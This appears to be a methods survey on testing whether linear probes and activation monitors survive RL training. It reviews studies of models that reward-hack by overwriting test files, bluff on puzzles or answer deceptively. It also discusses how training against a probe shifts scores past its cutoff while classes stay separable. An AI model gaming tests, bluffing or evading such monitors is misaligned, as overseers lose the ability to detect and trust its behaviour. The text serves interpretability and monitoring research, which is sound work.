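The frozen probe is fit only on the starting model, so if it still separates the two classes after RL, the direction that carried the signal before RL still carries it. High scores from probes refit on each checkpoint can't show this, because refitting finds whichever direction works best on that checkpoint.

If the frozen probe fails but a refit probe succeeds, RL moved an existing representation rather than making a new signal decodable. This conclusion holds only if the frozen probe worked before RL. If it had scored 0.52 on the starting model, there would have been no working direction to freeze, and its failure after RL would be uninformative.

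A direction that "moved" could have turned gradually during RL, or RL could have erased the old separation and built another one elsewhere. Refitting probes on checkpoints from the middle of the run can sometimes distinguish these cases. An AUROC that dips and then recovers suggests that the old separation faded before the new one formed, but an AUROC that stays high is consistent with either.

### What to keep fixed

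Freezing a probe means leaving w and b, the layer, the token position, the averages and spreads used to rescale the activations, and the cutoff unchanged. The researcher chooses all of these using the starting model's fitting and validation data, then runs the same test texts through both models.

The rescaling is the easiest part to get wrong. Many probing programs subtract the average activation of whatever data they receive. If the program recomputes that average on the RL-trained model, it silently removes any shift common to all the activations. The result is still a reasonable test of the probe's direction, but it no longer shows whether the old probe would have worked unchanged.

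Besides AUROC, the researcher should report each class's average score, and the recall and false-alarm rate at the old cutoff (the shares of positive and negative examples, respectively, that score above it). The researcher should also compare the frozen probe with a probe refit at the same layer. If the frozen probe is at layer 20 and the refit probe is at layer 27, the comparison can't separate a change in direction from the change in layer.

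### Rotation and shift

RL can disrupt a frozen probe in two quite different ways. Let δ be the average activation of the RL-trained model on positive examples minus its average on negative ones, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. The frozen probe's separation, in standard deviations of its own score, is

d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the gap between the classes along the old direction, and the denominator is the spread along it. If the activations vary equally and independently in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1, this simplifies to

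d′ = ‖δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and δ.

Suppose the class averages start 4 standard deviations apart, with the cutoff halfway between them. Each average is 2 standard deviations from the cutoff, so recall is 98% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. If RL rotates the line between the averages by 60° around its midpoint, the separation along the old direction falls to 4 × cos 60° = 2 standard deviations, and the frozen probe's AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.92.

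Suppose RL adds the same vector to every activation, which lowers every score by 3 standard deviations. The average score of the positives drops from 2 standard deviations above the cutoff to 1 below it. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.998, but recall falls from 98% to 16%.

| Change during RL | Frozen AUROC | Recall at old cutoff | False alarms at old cutoff | Refit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
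| None | 0.998 | 98% | 2% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.993 | 96% | 4% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 3 | 0.998 | 16% | about 0% | 0.998 |
| All scores rise by 3 | 0.998 | about 100% | 84% | 0.998 |

A rotation has to be large before it lowers AUROC much. A shift never affects AUROC, but it can make the old cutoff useless by causing it to flag almost everything or almost nothing.

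Recentring helps to distinguish a shift from a rotation. The researcher runs a set of unlabelled prompts through both models, computes the average change in activation, and subtracts it from the RL-trained model's activations. In the table, this would restore the original recall after either shift and change nothing after a rotation. The prompts have to be the same for both models, because a different mix of classes would also look like a shift.

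### When the ranking survives and the cutoff fails

Bottman and Oblomkov found a clear case of this in their logic puzzles, where a model can bluff by answering "derivable" without a proof. They fitted a linear probe for derivability at layer 27 of their starting model, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff during RL. Each of these models gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of underivable puzzles. The probe's AUROC on them was between 0.92 and 0.99, but at its original cutoff it classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable.

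They describe the underivable puzzles as having moved along the probe's direction, but in the most extreme model the derivable puzzles probably moved too. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, having 98% of underivable puzzles above the cutoff puts their average about 2 standard deviations above it. An AUROC of at least 0.92 puts the derivable average at least 2 standard deviations higher still, or at least about 4 above the cutoff. If the derivable puzzles had already been that far above a cutoff midway between the two averages before RL, those averages would have been about 8 standard deviations apart.

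The runs that ended honest serve as a control because they used the same algorithm and starting model with different payoffs. In these runs, the frozen probe still classified 91% to 99.6% of puzzles correctly at its old cutoff. Some of these models had begun to bluff and then stopped. The shift therefore accompanied the bluffing and was not a general effect of RL on these puzzles.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a model that bluffs still represents the truth. Their result supports this, but it can be read another way. The starting model was about 99% honest on underivable puzzles, so the correct verdict and the verdict it was about to give were almost always the same. A probe fitted on that model could have learned either one, or a mixture. If the probe's direction partly reflects the upcoming verdict, we would expect a shift towards "derivable". The remaining separation could reflect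 knowledge of the truth, or a leftover inclination towards the correct verdict that is too weak to change the one the model gives.

On either reading, the direction existed before RL, but it may have arisen during fine-tuning, because the starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after further training on matched derivable and underivable puzzles. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that RL created the distinction, but it can't show that pretraining created it.

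Training against a probe can produce a similar shift. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used a frozen probe for harmful text as part of the training signal. During fine-tuning, the average scores of harmful and harmless completions both fell until the harmful average was on the harmless side of the fixed boundary, but the two classes stayed separable. Lowering every score is an easy way to satisfy a penalty on the probe's score. The reward in the logic puzzles did not involve the probe, so a shift can also arise as a side effect of learning to bluff.

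### When refitting recovers only part of the loss

Ravulapalli and Chadha got a more mixed result when they probed a GRPO run on code. At each checkpoint of a public 7-billion-parameter model, the probe had to pick, from a pool of 25 items, the one that a prompt had paired with a particular name, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.04.

Accuracy started at 0.864 and fell by 0.150 with the frozen probe and by 0.072 with the refit probe. Refitting thus recovered just over half of the loss. It looks as if the representation moved and also became less linearly decodable.

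These figures are accuracies over many classes, and such accuracies react to shifts in a way that AUROC does not. The probe computes one score for each item k,

score_k = w_k·h + b_k

and picks the highest. If RL adds a vector c to every activation, score_k changes by w_k·c. That amount differs between items, so the winner can change even though the classes are exactly as separable as before. Some of the frozen probe's loss could therefore be a shift that recentring would remove.

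Ravulapalli and Chadha report a downward trend for the refit probe (p = 0.012), but this result is also uncertain because another of their measurements on the same run showed no detectable trend in refit accuracy. The prompts test memory for arbitrary pairings, which the coding reward did not directly target. A refit probe might do better or worse on a cue that tells the model how to earn reward.

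After model updates other than RL, a refit probe can recover almost all the performance that the frozen probe lost. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes for four safety-related properties on two instruction-tuned models, froze the probes, and tested them after the models were updated. The frozen probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC in about 43% of tests after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and in about 2% after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. In the 42 cases where Duan fitted new probes on the updated models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. None of the updates used RL, so these results show that frozen probes can fail while the signal survives, but not how often RL has that effect.

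Duan also repaired frozen probes without labels. For each updated model, he ran prompts through the old and new versions and fitted a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones. Applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was fairly lenient, since a case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Random rotations and mismatched prompt pairs made the probes worse, so the map had to capture a real correspondence between the two models.

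Such a repair doesn't show that the old direction survived. Because

w·(Ah) = (Aᵀw)·h

the repaired probe is simply another linear probe on the new activations, with Aᵀw as its direction. What makes it useful for questions of origin is that it learns this direction from the starting model's activations, with no labels from the updated model. If the method worked after an RL run, it would show that the RL-trained model still carries, in linearly recoverable form, what the starting model's probe was reading.

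### Why the angle between two probes can mislead

Instead of running a frozen probe, some researchers fit one direction on each model and report the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. A low cosine could mean that RL reorganised the representation, but it also has several less interesting explanations.

The cosine between the original and new directions doesn't measure how far apart the classes are. Suppose the classes start 4 standard deviations apart, and after RL the direction between them has a cosine of 0.5 with the original. If the gap is still 4, the frozen probe separates the classes by 2 and has an AUROC of 0.92. But RL might instead have kept the original gap and added a second one of about 6.9 at right angles to it. The combined gap is then 8 and the cosine is again 0.5, but the frozen probe still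 separates the classes by 4 and has an AUROC of 0.998.

Sampling noise can also lower the cosine when nothing has changed. For probes based on the difference between class averages, under the same assumption of equal variation in D directions, two probes fitted on separate examples from a single model have a cosine of about

d² / (d² + 2D/n)

where d is the separation along the ideal direction and n is the number of examples per class. With d = 6, D = 4,096 and n = 200, this is 36/(36 + 40.96), or about 0.47. Each probe has an AUROC of 0.998, yet the angle between them is about 62°. In thousands of dimensions, two directions can share enough of the signal to work well while most of what remains in each is unrelated noise.

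A reported cosine therefore needs a refit-noise baseline. The researcher splits the fitting problems into two halves and fits a probe on each half for each model. Let c₀₀ be the cosine between the starting model's two probes, c₁₁ the same for the RL-trained model, and c₀₁ the cosine between the starting model's probe from one half and the RL-trained model's probe from the other. Averaging over many random splits makes all three more stable. For difference-of-averages probes, a rough correction for noise is

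cos θ ≈ c₀₁ / √(c₀₀ · c₁₁)

If c₀₀ and c₁₁ are both 0.47 and c₀₁ is 0.45, the corrected cosine is about 0.96, which means a rotation of about 17°. Without the correction, the same 0.45 would suggest a rotation of 63°. The correction is less reliable for logistic regression, where comparing c₀₁ directly with c₀₀ and c₁₁ is safer.

Using separate halves of the examples matters because shared examples can inflate the cosine between the two probes. If RL barely changed the activations, two probes fitted on the same 20 examples will make nearly the same errors and agree almost perfectly, even if both are poor estimates of the true direction.

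The cosine between two directions also depends on how the activations are scaled, because a few coordinates in the residual stream can have very large values and dominate it. Tsatsos compared the directions that separate unsafe from safe prompts in a base model and in its successor. In one model family, the cosine on unscaled activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out. After he divided each coordinate in both models by its spread in the base model, the cosine was stable at about 0.82.

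### Measured angles

Wu and Tang's concept directions show the smallest reported change after RL with a loophole. For each of three concepts (taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated), they wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences, using 60 to compute the direction and 20 for validation. They used activations at the last token, from layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model. Each concept's direction in the starting model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its direction in the hacking model and with its direction in a model trained without the loophole.

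Noise would make the directions differ and lower the cosine, so it can't explain a value as high as 0.99, but the choice of sentences and units may have raised it. All the models read the same sentence pairs, and the formula uses unscaled activations. In Tsatsos's largest model family, the unscaled cosine averaged 0.976, compared with only 0.861 after rescaling. RL on code could also change what a model computes at the end of a coding prompt without changing its response to everyday sentences. The 0.99 therefore shows only that a general shortcut direction hardly moved on general text.

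Wu and Tang also used the shortcut direction from before RL to score the programs that their models wrote during training. It separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, even though it came from sentences unrelated to code. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. But the hacks visibly redefine the test function, so a string search might detect them equally well. If the AUROC pools answers from the whole run, the direction's scores could also partly reflect which checkpoint wrote each answer, since most hacks would come from later checkpoints.

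Tsatsos had hoped to test RL more directly. In a preliminary run, he applied his probes for harmful requests to public checkpoints that others had trained from the same base models by RL alone. AUROC changed by at most 0.002, and the direction between the class averages had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the original. But the models had barely changed. On the same prompts, their activations had cosines of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the distance between the two was under 2% of the vectors' length. He left these checkpoints out of his main results because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after RL substantially changes a model.

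His main results, which don't involve RL, show how far the direction can rotate while a probe still works. Distillation, meaning fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model, rotated the direction by 30° to 35°. If this rotation were the only change, the geometry above implies that a frozen probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation a refit probe could achieve. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98%, and their AUROC was within about 0.01 of its value on the base models. One possible reason is that the class averages moved apart along directions in which activations already vary a lot. That increases the angle between the averages but gives a refit probe little extra separation.

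Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction. Distillation had rotated much of the activation space, not the representation of harm in particular. A study of reward hacking should include such controls before attributing a rotation to learning the hack.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much larger rotation. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint trained by others with GRPO on school mathematics. The probes were fit to distinguish 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions at the last token of the prompt. Averaged over the model's 28 layers, the cosine between the two models' probe directions was 0.453 for differences of averages and 0.445 for logistic regression. The cosine was lowest, at about 0.17, near layer 15. Refit probes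 had an AUROC of 1.00 on both models.

Nabi concludes that GRPO preserved the distinction but substantially reorganised its geometry. He didn't report how well the starting model's probe works on the GRPO model, which would have been the direct test. The probe could still work at a cosine of 0.453. If the original separation was 6 and the gap rotated without changing length, the frozen probe would have an AUROC of about 0.97 at that cosine, and about 0.77 at a cosine of 0.17.

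Part of the rotation may be noise, because Nabi did not measure how much two probes on the same model differ. The closest substitute is the agreement between his two fitting methods on the starting model, an average cosine of about 0.85. That is well above 0.45, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the result, but the two methods used the same examples, which may have inflated their agreement. He also acknowledges having no control directions, so the rotation may not be specific to this distinction. A word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.991 on the same prompts, so the directions may mostly reflect the vocabulary of mathematics.

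The size of the change is surprising. The same prompt's activations in Nabi's two models had an average cosine of about 0.76 across layers, falling to 0.49 at the last layer. The corresponding cosines for Tsatsos's distilled models, which had trained on 800,000 examples, ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. The two studies read different positions and prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it is worth checking whether the model Nabi calls the base is the exact checkpoint the public GRPO run started from. If it isn't, some of the change came from other training.

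### Why the results differ

The RL checkpoints that Tsatsos tried and the GRPO checkpoint that Nabi used are near opposite extremes in how far training moved the model, and their probe directions differ accordingly. Describing a test only as "after RL" is therefore too vague. A researcher should report how much the activations on the test texts changed, measured without labels, alongside the frozen probe's score. A large change in behaviour isn't a substitute for this measurement, because RL can make a model hack by changing how it uses a signal (the subject of the next section) while barely changing the signal's representation.

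How well a probe works after fine-tuning also depends on what it detects. Under one set of updates, Duan found that AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones. He suggests that narrow properties close to the surface of the text may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning disturbs more easily. The presence of the word "writable" in a coding prompt is a similarly narrow property, so the stability of a probe for a broad concept such as taking shortcuts is weak evidence that a probe for "writable" would be stable.

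The token position also affects how well a frozen probe works. In a small comparison by Duan, frozen probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 AUROC, while those on prompts lost 0.030. A frozen probe for a leaked answer might still work at the end of the prompt but fail a few hundred tokens into the reply.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted their directions on the puzzles that RL then trained on, so they tested the representation most exposed to the reward. Wu and Tang took theirs from sentences far from the training task, where RL was less likely to change anything. Fitting on the training puzzles is more informative for claims about a hack-linked signal, provided that the individual test problems are new to both models.

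How well the starting model's probe works on the RL-trained model also depends on whether training used the probe. Fel and colleagues used probe scores to discourage reward hacking during RL. Their original probe stayed largely reliable when the scores affected only which answers training reinforced. It became much less reliable when training could also adjust the weights directly to lower a given text's score, although newly fitted linear probes could still detect hacking. If a frozen probe fails after such training, it may be because training optimized against it, so the cleanest test of how RL changed a signal uses a probe that played no part in the reward.

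## Testing whether RL changed how the signal is used

A probe can detect a signal linked to the hack equally well before and after RL, and along the same direction, even though the model goes from never overwriting the tests to overwriting them whenever it can. In that case, RL probably taught the model to act on a feature it already had, a change that probe scores can't detect. In the earlier example where h = Z, RL did not change h but raised its effect on the hack's logit from 1 to 4.

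A researcher can measure such an effect in a real model by editing the cue in the prompt, pushing the activations along the signal's direction, or copying activations from one checkpoint into the other.

### Scoring a hack that the model never writes

The starting model may hack so rarely that counting hacks in its samples would not reveal an intervention's effect. Suppose a hack has a log-probability of −20 (in natural logarithms) and an intervention raises it to −16. The hack is now about 55 times as likely, but the model would still write it only about once in nine million attempts.

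The researcher can instead write the hack in advance and calculate how probable each model finds it. Feed the model the prompt x followed by the hacking reply, and add up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. Do the same with an honest reply, and subtract:

s(x) = log p(hack | x) − log p(honest | x)

A positive s means the model gives the hack a higher probability than the other reply. Neither model has to generate text. The simplest method is to choose two replies that differ at their first token and score only that token, because the rest of a long program adds noise. The researcher should also try several hacks, in case RL taught the model a different one from the first one tested.

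Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this kind of score to compare six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. He asked each model whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and scored each response by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answer words. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the answers alone gave almost no information, but the log-probabilities still varied from text to text. He excluded conditions from his statistical comparisons if the two answer words together had less than 30% of the probability, which is a sensible rule for single-token scores.

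### Editing the cue

The cheapest test changes only the prompt.

1. Write matched pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the test file is writable or read-only.
2. Compute s for every prompt in both models.
3. For each model, compute the cue effect C, the average of s(writable) − s(read-only).
4. Compare C in the RL-trained model with C in the starting model.

Here are invented results for two possible outcomes of RL:

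| Model | s, writable | s, read-only | Cue effect C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −12 | −13 | 1 |
| RL-trained model A | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| RL-trained model B | 3 | −12 | 15 |

If the two scored replies were the only options, model A would hack on 27% of writable prompts and 12% of read-only ones, while the starting model would almost never hack. The gap between the two kinds of prompt has grown from almost nothing to 15 percentage points because RL made model A more likely to hack on both. The cue still shifts model A's log-odds of hacking by the same amount as before RL. It gained influence only in model B.

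C can also grow because RL made all the model's log-odds more extreme. In one experiment, Laubrock changed the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt between 20% and 80%. A judge who took the figure at face value would shift the log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. These larger shifts don't by themselves show greater reliance on the stated share, because the post-trained models' log-odds also varied far more between texts of the same class. In standard deviations of that variation, the shifts were 0.9 to 3.3 for the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 for the post-trained ones. The shifts also depended on wording. Stating the human share first cut one post-trained model's shift from 10.65 to 5.61.

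The main control is therefore an edit of similar size that has nothing to do with hacking, such as renaming the test file or making a log file writable instead. If that edit's effect also grows fifteenfold after RL, the growth is not specific to the cue. Using several wordings of the cue and a control run without a loophole also helps test whether the growth is specific. The researcher can check for damage by scoring ordinary correct programs under each edit.

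If C is the same in both models, RL may still have taught the model to use the cue for a hack that the researcher didn't score, or to use it only after some written reasoning. If C has risen, the test doesn't show where the change happened. RL could have changed what later layers do with the signal, or changed the representation in a way the probe missed.

### Adding the signal's direction

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs.

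1. On the starting model, compute v, the average activation on writable prompts minus the average on read-only ones, at a chosen layer and position.
2. Run the same prompts through each model twice, once adding αv at that layer and position and once subtracting it, where α sets the size of the step.
3. Compute the steering effect E = [s(with αv added) − s(with αv subtracted)] / 2.
4. Compare E between the two models.
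5. Repeat with a v computed on the RL-trained model.

In the example with h = Z, a step of 0.5 gives E = 0.5 before RL and E = 2 after it.

The step should keep activations within the range that real prompts produce. Laubrock mainly used steps of 2 standard deviations along the direction, which left 48% to 77% of the shifted texts inside the observed range. Larger steps produce activations that no prompt would, and the model's response to those is weak evidence of how it normally works.

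Random directions of the same length are the basic control, but they can be too weak a test because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they mostly miss the few directions along which activations vary a lot. Laubrock drew half of his 100 control directions from the 20 directions of greatest variation and made the other half from differences between random halves of the texts. He also steered along the direction that the model's own answers follow, which should change the answers. In 4 of 25 cases, it moved them no more than controls of equal length did, so a null result for the signal's direction would be uninformative in those cases.

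Steering can also damage the model. If adding v lowers the log-probability of ordinary correct programs, s may rise only because the honest reply is one of those programs. The researcher should report both parts of s and the steered model's coding accuracy on unrelated problems.

Steering at the last token of the prompt is a partly circular test. If s depends roughly linearly on the activation there, moving the activation by the gap between the class averages must reproduce the difference in s between the classes, which is C. Laubrock therefore treats his steering results as a consistency check. Steering is more informative at an earlier position, or with a vector from the other checkpoint.

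If the result is null, the model may still use the signal along another direction, or the reply may change only when several features change together.

### A base-model direction that works only after fine-tuning

The best-known result of this kind concerns backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought, often with the word "Wait", and tries another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built from it. (A workshop listing gives the work's title as *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*.)

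They had another language model mark the backtracking in 300 of the reasoning model's outputs, then ran the same outputs through both models. For each model, they took the average layer 10 activation 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the average layer 10 activation over all the text. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model induced backtracking about as effectively as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the representation and that fine-tuning made it trigger backtracking. The vector doesn't directly raise the output scores of words like "wait", so it must work through later layers. It also induced more backtracking than several controls, including vectors for other kinds of reasoning step,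 although random noise increased backtracking somewhat too.

We would expect this pattern if training connects an existing feature to a new behaviour, but the training was distillation rather than RL, and the study covers only one pair of models. The null result in the base model is also weaker than it looks, because Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of "wait" and "hmm" in generated text, which can stay at zero while the underlying probability rises many times over. Measuring the probability of a fixed continuation such as "Wait" in both models, with and without steering, would show whether steering had any effect on the base model.

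The vector was a poor probe because it was present in much text without backtracking and absent from some text with it. Ward and colleagues therefore suspect it is one of several triggers for backtracking. A researcher looking only for directions with a high AUROC might never have tested it.

### Removing the direction

In the ablation version of the test, the researcher removes the component of the activations along v in both models and records how far C falls. Suppose C falls from 15 to 3 in the RL-trained model and stays at 1 in the starting model. Then the RL-trained model's response to the cue depends on something along v, while the starting model's weak response doesn't. Ablating only the RL-trained model, as Beigi and colleagues did, doesn't allow that comparison.

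*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither a large fall nor the absence of one proves whether the model needed the information. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets, deleted the direction that a probe had found, and fitted a new probe on what remained. The new probe matched the old one's accuracy of 1.000 in one model, and scored 0.988 compared with 0.987 in another.

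Jiang explains this with two copies of the same information. Suppose the activations are h = (Z, Z) and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, Z). The model's answers get much worse if it uses the first copy and don't change if it uses the second, although the activations contain Z in both cases.

Comparing checkpoints can be misleading when the model has two copies of the signal. Suppose the starting model's reply depends on the second copy, and RL moves that dependence to the first without strengthening it. Ablating the first copy would have no effect before RL and a large effect after it, which would wrongly suggest that RL had connected the signal to behaviour for the first time. The cue-editing test would reveal this mistake, because C would be the same in both models.

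A stronger ablation starts by fitting a probe, removing its direction, and fitting another on what remains, until no linear probe beats chance. All those directions are then removed from the running model at once. On two of Jiang's tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. When the whole set was removed, they lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 3.9% when the same number of random directions was removed.

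The comparison with random directions is essential when many directions are deleted. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional transformer reduced its above-chance accuracy by 59%. In pretrained models with at least 768 dimensions, Jiang's procedure usually reached its limit of 256 directions before the probes fell to chance. A model with 4,096 dimensions could need many more deletions.

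Even after complete erasure, the model might still use the signal in a form that no linear probe can read. The word "writable" would also still be available at its own position, where later layers could read it again. In one of Jiang's runs, no linear probe could find the target after the erasure, but the model still solved the task.

### Why the probe's weights are a poor guide

A probe can also put weight on features that have little to do with the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe for whether each statement was true. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one.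 Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Every output was still "True" or "False", so the removals hadn't simply broken the model.

Removing the probe's direction entirely changed 18% of the answers, so the direction did affect the model. The mistake was to assume that the features most aligned with the probe account for this effect. Removing a different set of 16 features, chosen by how strongly each one fires as well as by its alignment, changed 17.6% of them.

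The direction a logistic-regression probe finds depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how strongly to penalize large weights. When Tiwari and colleagues varied this penalty, training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but the 30 most heavily weighted features could change almost completely. A difference of class averages has no penalty to choose, so it is a safer direction to steer along or remove.

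Of 90 changed answers, 86 went from "True" to "False", so the ablation pushed the model towards one answer and didn't make it more honest. An ablation that lowers the hacking rate could likewise push the model towards honest-looking replies in general. Comparing its effect on writable and read-only prompts would show whether it does.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried their method on a published reward-hacking probe that detects code with hard-coded answers to the visible tests. The autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin, and removing the selected features hardly changed the probe's predictions on the original activations. They rightly drew no conclusion about what the model uses. Before interpreting any null result, a researcher should check that the intervention altered the signal.

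### Copying activations between checkpoints

Patching replaces some of one model's activations with another's. It works here because the two checkpoints have the same architecture and closely related weights.

1. Run the donor model on the matched prompts and save the residual stream after layer k at every position.
2. Run the recipient model on the same prompts. After layer k, overwrite its activations at the chosen positions with the donor's and let it continue.
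3. Compute C for the patched model and the share of the difference that the patch transferred:

share = (C_patched − C_recipient) / (C_donor − C_recipient)

4. Repeat for different layers and for different positions: the tokens of the cue, the tokens after it, the last token, and the whole prompt.
5. Swap donor and recipient.

In the earlier example, C was 1 for the starting model and 15 for RL-trained model B. Suppose that copying B's layer 16 activations for the cue into the starting model raises C to 1.3, which is 2% of the difference between the models, and copying the activations after the cue instead raises it to 14, which is 93%. Then by layer 16, almost all of the difference is in the positions after the cue, and the starting model's own upper layers can turn it into a hack.

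If copying the whole prompt transfers nothing, the change must lie in the layers above k. The example with h = Z behaves like this, because h is identical in both models and only the step after it differs. (The conclusion requires a score that depends only on the first token of the reply. Later reply tokens also draw on lower layers, which the patch leaves alone.)

Copying a model's activations into itself should change nothing, so any change points to a bug in the code. Jiang points out that some software returns the last layer's activations after an extra normalisation step, so a researcher can save one quantity and overwrite another without noticing. As a control, the researcher can add a random vector with the same norm as the difference between the donor's and recipient's activations. Patching in activations from a model trained with RL but without a loophole shows how much effect patches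 from any RL run would have. The patched model should also still write ordinary code, since a mixture of two models can behave unlike either.

A null result for the cue's tokens at layer 16 doesn't show that they are irrelevant, because information from the recipient's version of the cue has already reached later positions in earlier layers. A large share shows where the difference is at that layer, but not which computation produced it.

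### What probe transfer and patching found after post-training

Laubrock combined patching with probes he fitted on one checkpoint and tested on another. In the two models he patched at successive stages of training, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the changes occurred mainly during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages, which included RL, added little. His results are therefore evidence about post-training in general and only indirectly about RL.

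On the authorship task, probes transferred between the base and final models with little loss at the tokens of the text, an average of at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the text probes were at their maximum score and couldn't have revealed a small change, but on short chat messages, where they could, the largest loss was 0.16. Post-training thus left the information about the text nearly unchanged but altered what was available at the answer position. In four of the six model families, even probes fitted on the final model did worse at that position on at least one set of texts.

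The patching results mostly matched the probe results. On textbook summaries, fine-tuning lowered the d′ of Apertus's answers from 0.43 to −0.04. At layer 16 of 32, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the text into the base model left d′ at 0.43, while copying its activations for the question after the text lowered d′ to −0.42. Copying the base model's question activations into the fine-tuned model raised its d′ to 0.41. But in layers 2 to 12, copying the fine-tuned model's text activations into the base model reproduced 22% to 46% of the difference between the models, a change the probes had not detected. In OLMo 2, the text activations reproduced none of the difference at any layer.

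His second task is closer to the case of a near-perfect probe. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." At the last token of the prompt, probes separated true from false statements perfectly in both models, before and after post-training. The base models made little use of this separation in their answers, with a d′ of 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus. A negative value means the model ranked the statements backwards. Fine-tuning raised these values to 3.36 and 4.54.

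The base and fine-tuned models gave different answers, although the information was equally decodable from both. In Apertus, fine-tuning had mostly changed how the model used the information. The fine-tuned model's activations for the statement transferred at most 23% of the improvement to the base model, while those after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement. The statement's activations alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12. Every layer above belonged to the base model, so its upper layers could already use the new representation.

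A probe fitted on plain statements gave a hint of this. In both base models it ranked the negated statements backwards, as if "not" were missing, and after fine-tuning it ranked them correctly. A researcher studying writable test files could look for the same change by fitting a probe on "writable" and "read-only" and testing it on "not writable" and "not read-only".

Laubrock also ran a training experiment that is relevant to interpreting a frozen probe's failure. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgments of whether a news text was AI-written. The table shows the results on separate newspaper articles.

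| Added judgments | d′ of the answers | Probe-transfer loss at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.86 |

Random labels did not improve the answers, but the probe's loss was about four times as large as without the judgments. If a frozen probe fails at the position where the reply begins, training has changed the activations there, but the model may not be using the signal differently.

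## Judging the probe as a monitor

A hack-linked signal that predates RL is useful to a developer who wants an alarm, because the developer can fit and check a probe for it before RL starts. But this probe detects opportunities to hack, and the model may not take most of them. Suppose 5% of coding requests come with a writable test file and the model overwrites the tests on 2% of those, or one request per thousand. A perfect detector of writable files would catch every hack and have an AUROC of about 0.975 for hacking, but only one in 50 of its alarms would be for an actual hack.

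### Holding the cue fixed

A researcher can test whether a probe detects hacking or only the opportunity to hack by computing its AUROC within cued prompts, where a pure detector of opportunity scores 0.5. Honest answers should also score about the same on writable prompts as on read-only prompts. If they score higher on writable prompts, false alarms will be concentrated on the prompts where the monitor has to tell honest answers from hacks.

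*hacktrace* holds the cue fixed on a large scale, and its probes read the reply, where there is more to detect than at the end of the prompt. The data are 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition programming problems. In each attempt, the model writes code, sees the test results and can revise its answer, for up to three turns. The task has two versions, and the model may edit the test file in only one of them. The prompts told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and it took a shortcut in about a fifth of the attempts. GPT-5.4 labeled most of the attempts. A person who checked a sample of 305 without seeing the labels agreed with 97% of them.

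Each test problem comes in only one version, so comparing attempts at the same problem holds the permission fixed. The linear detector adds up the scores of 88 logistic-regression probes, which read different layers and sets of reply tokens. Its average AUROC within problems was 0.974. A detector that responded only to the permission would score 0.5, so these probes respond to the shortcut itself, or at least to its text.

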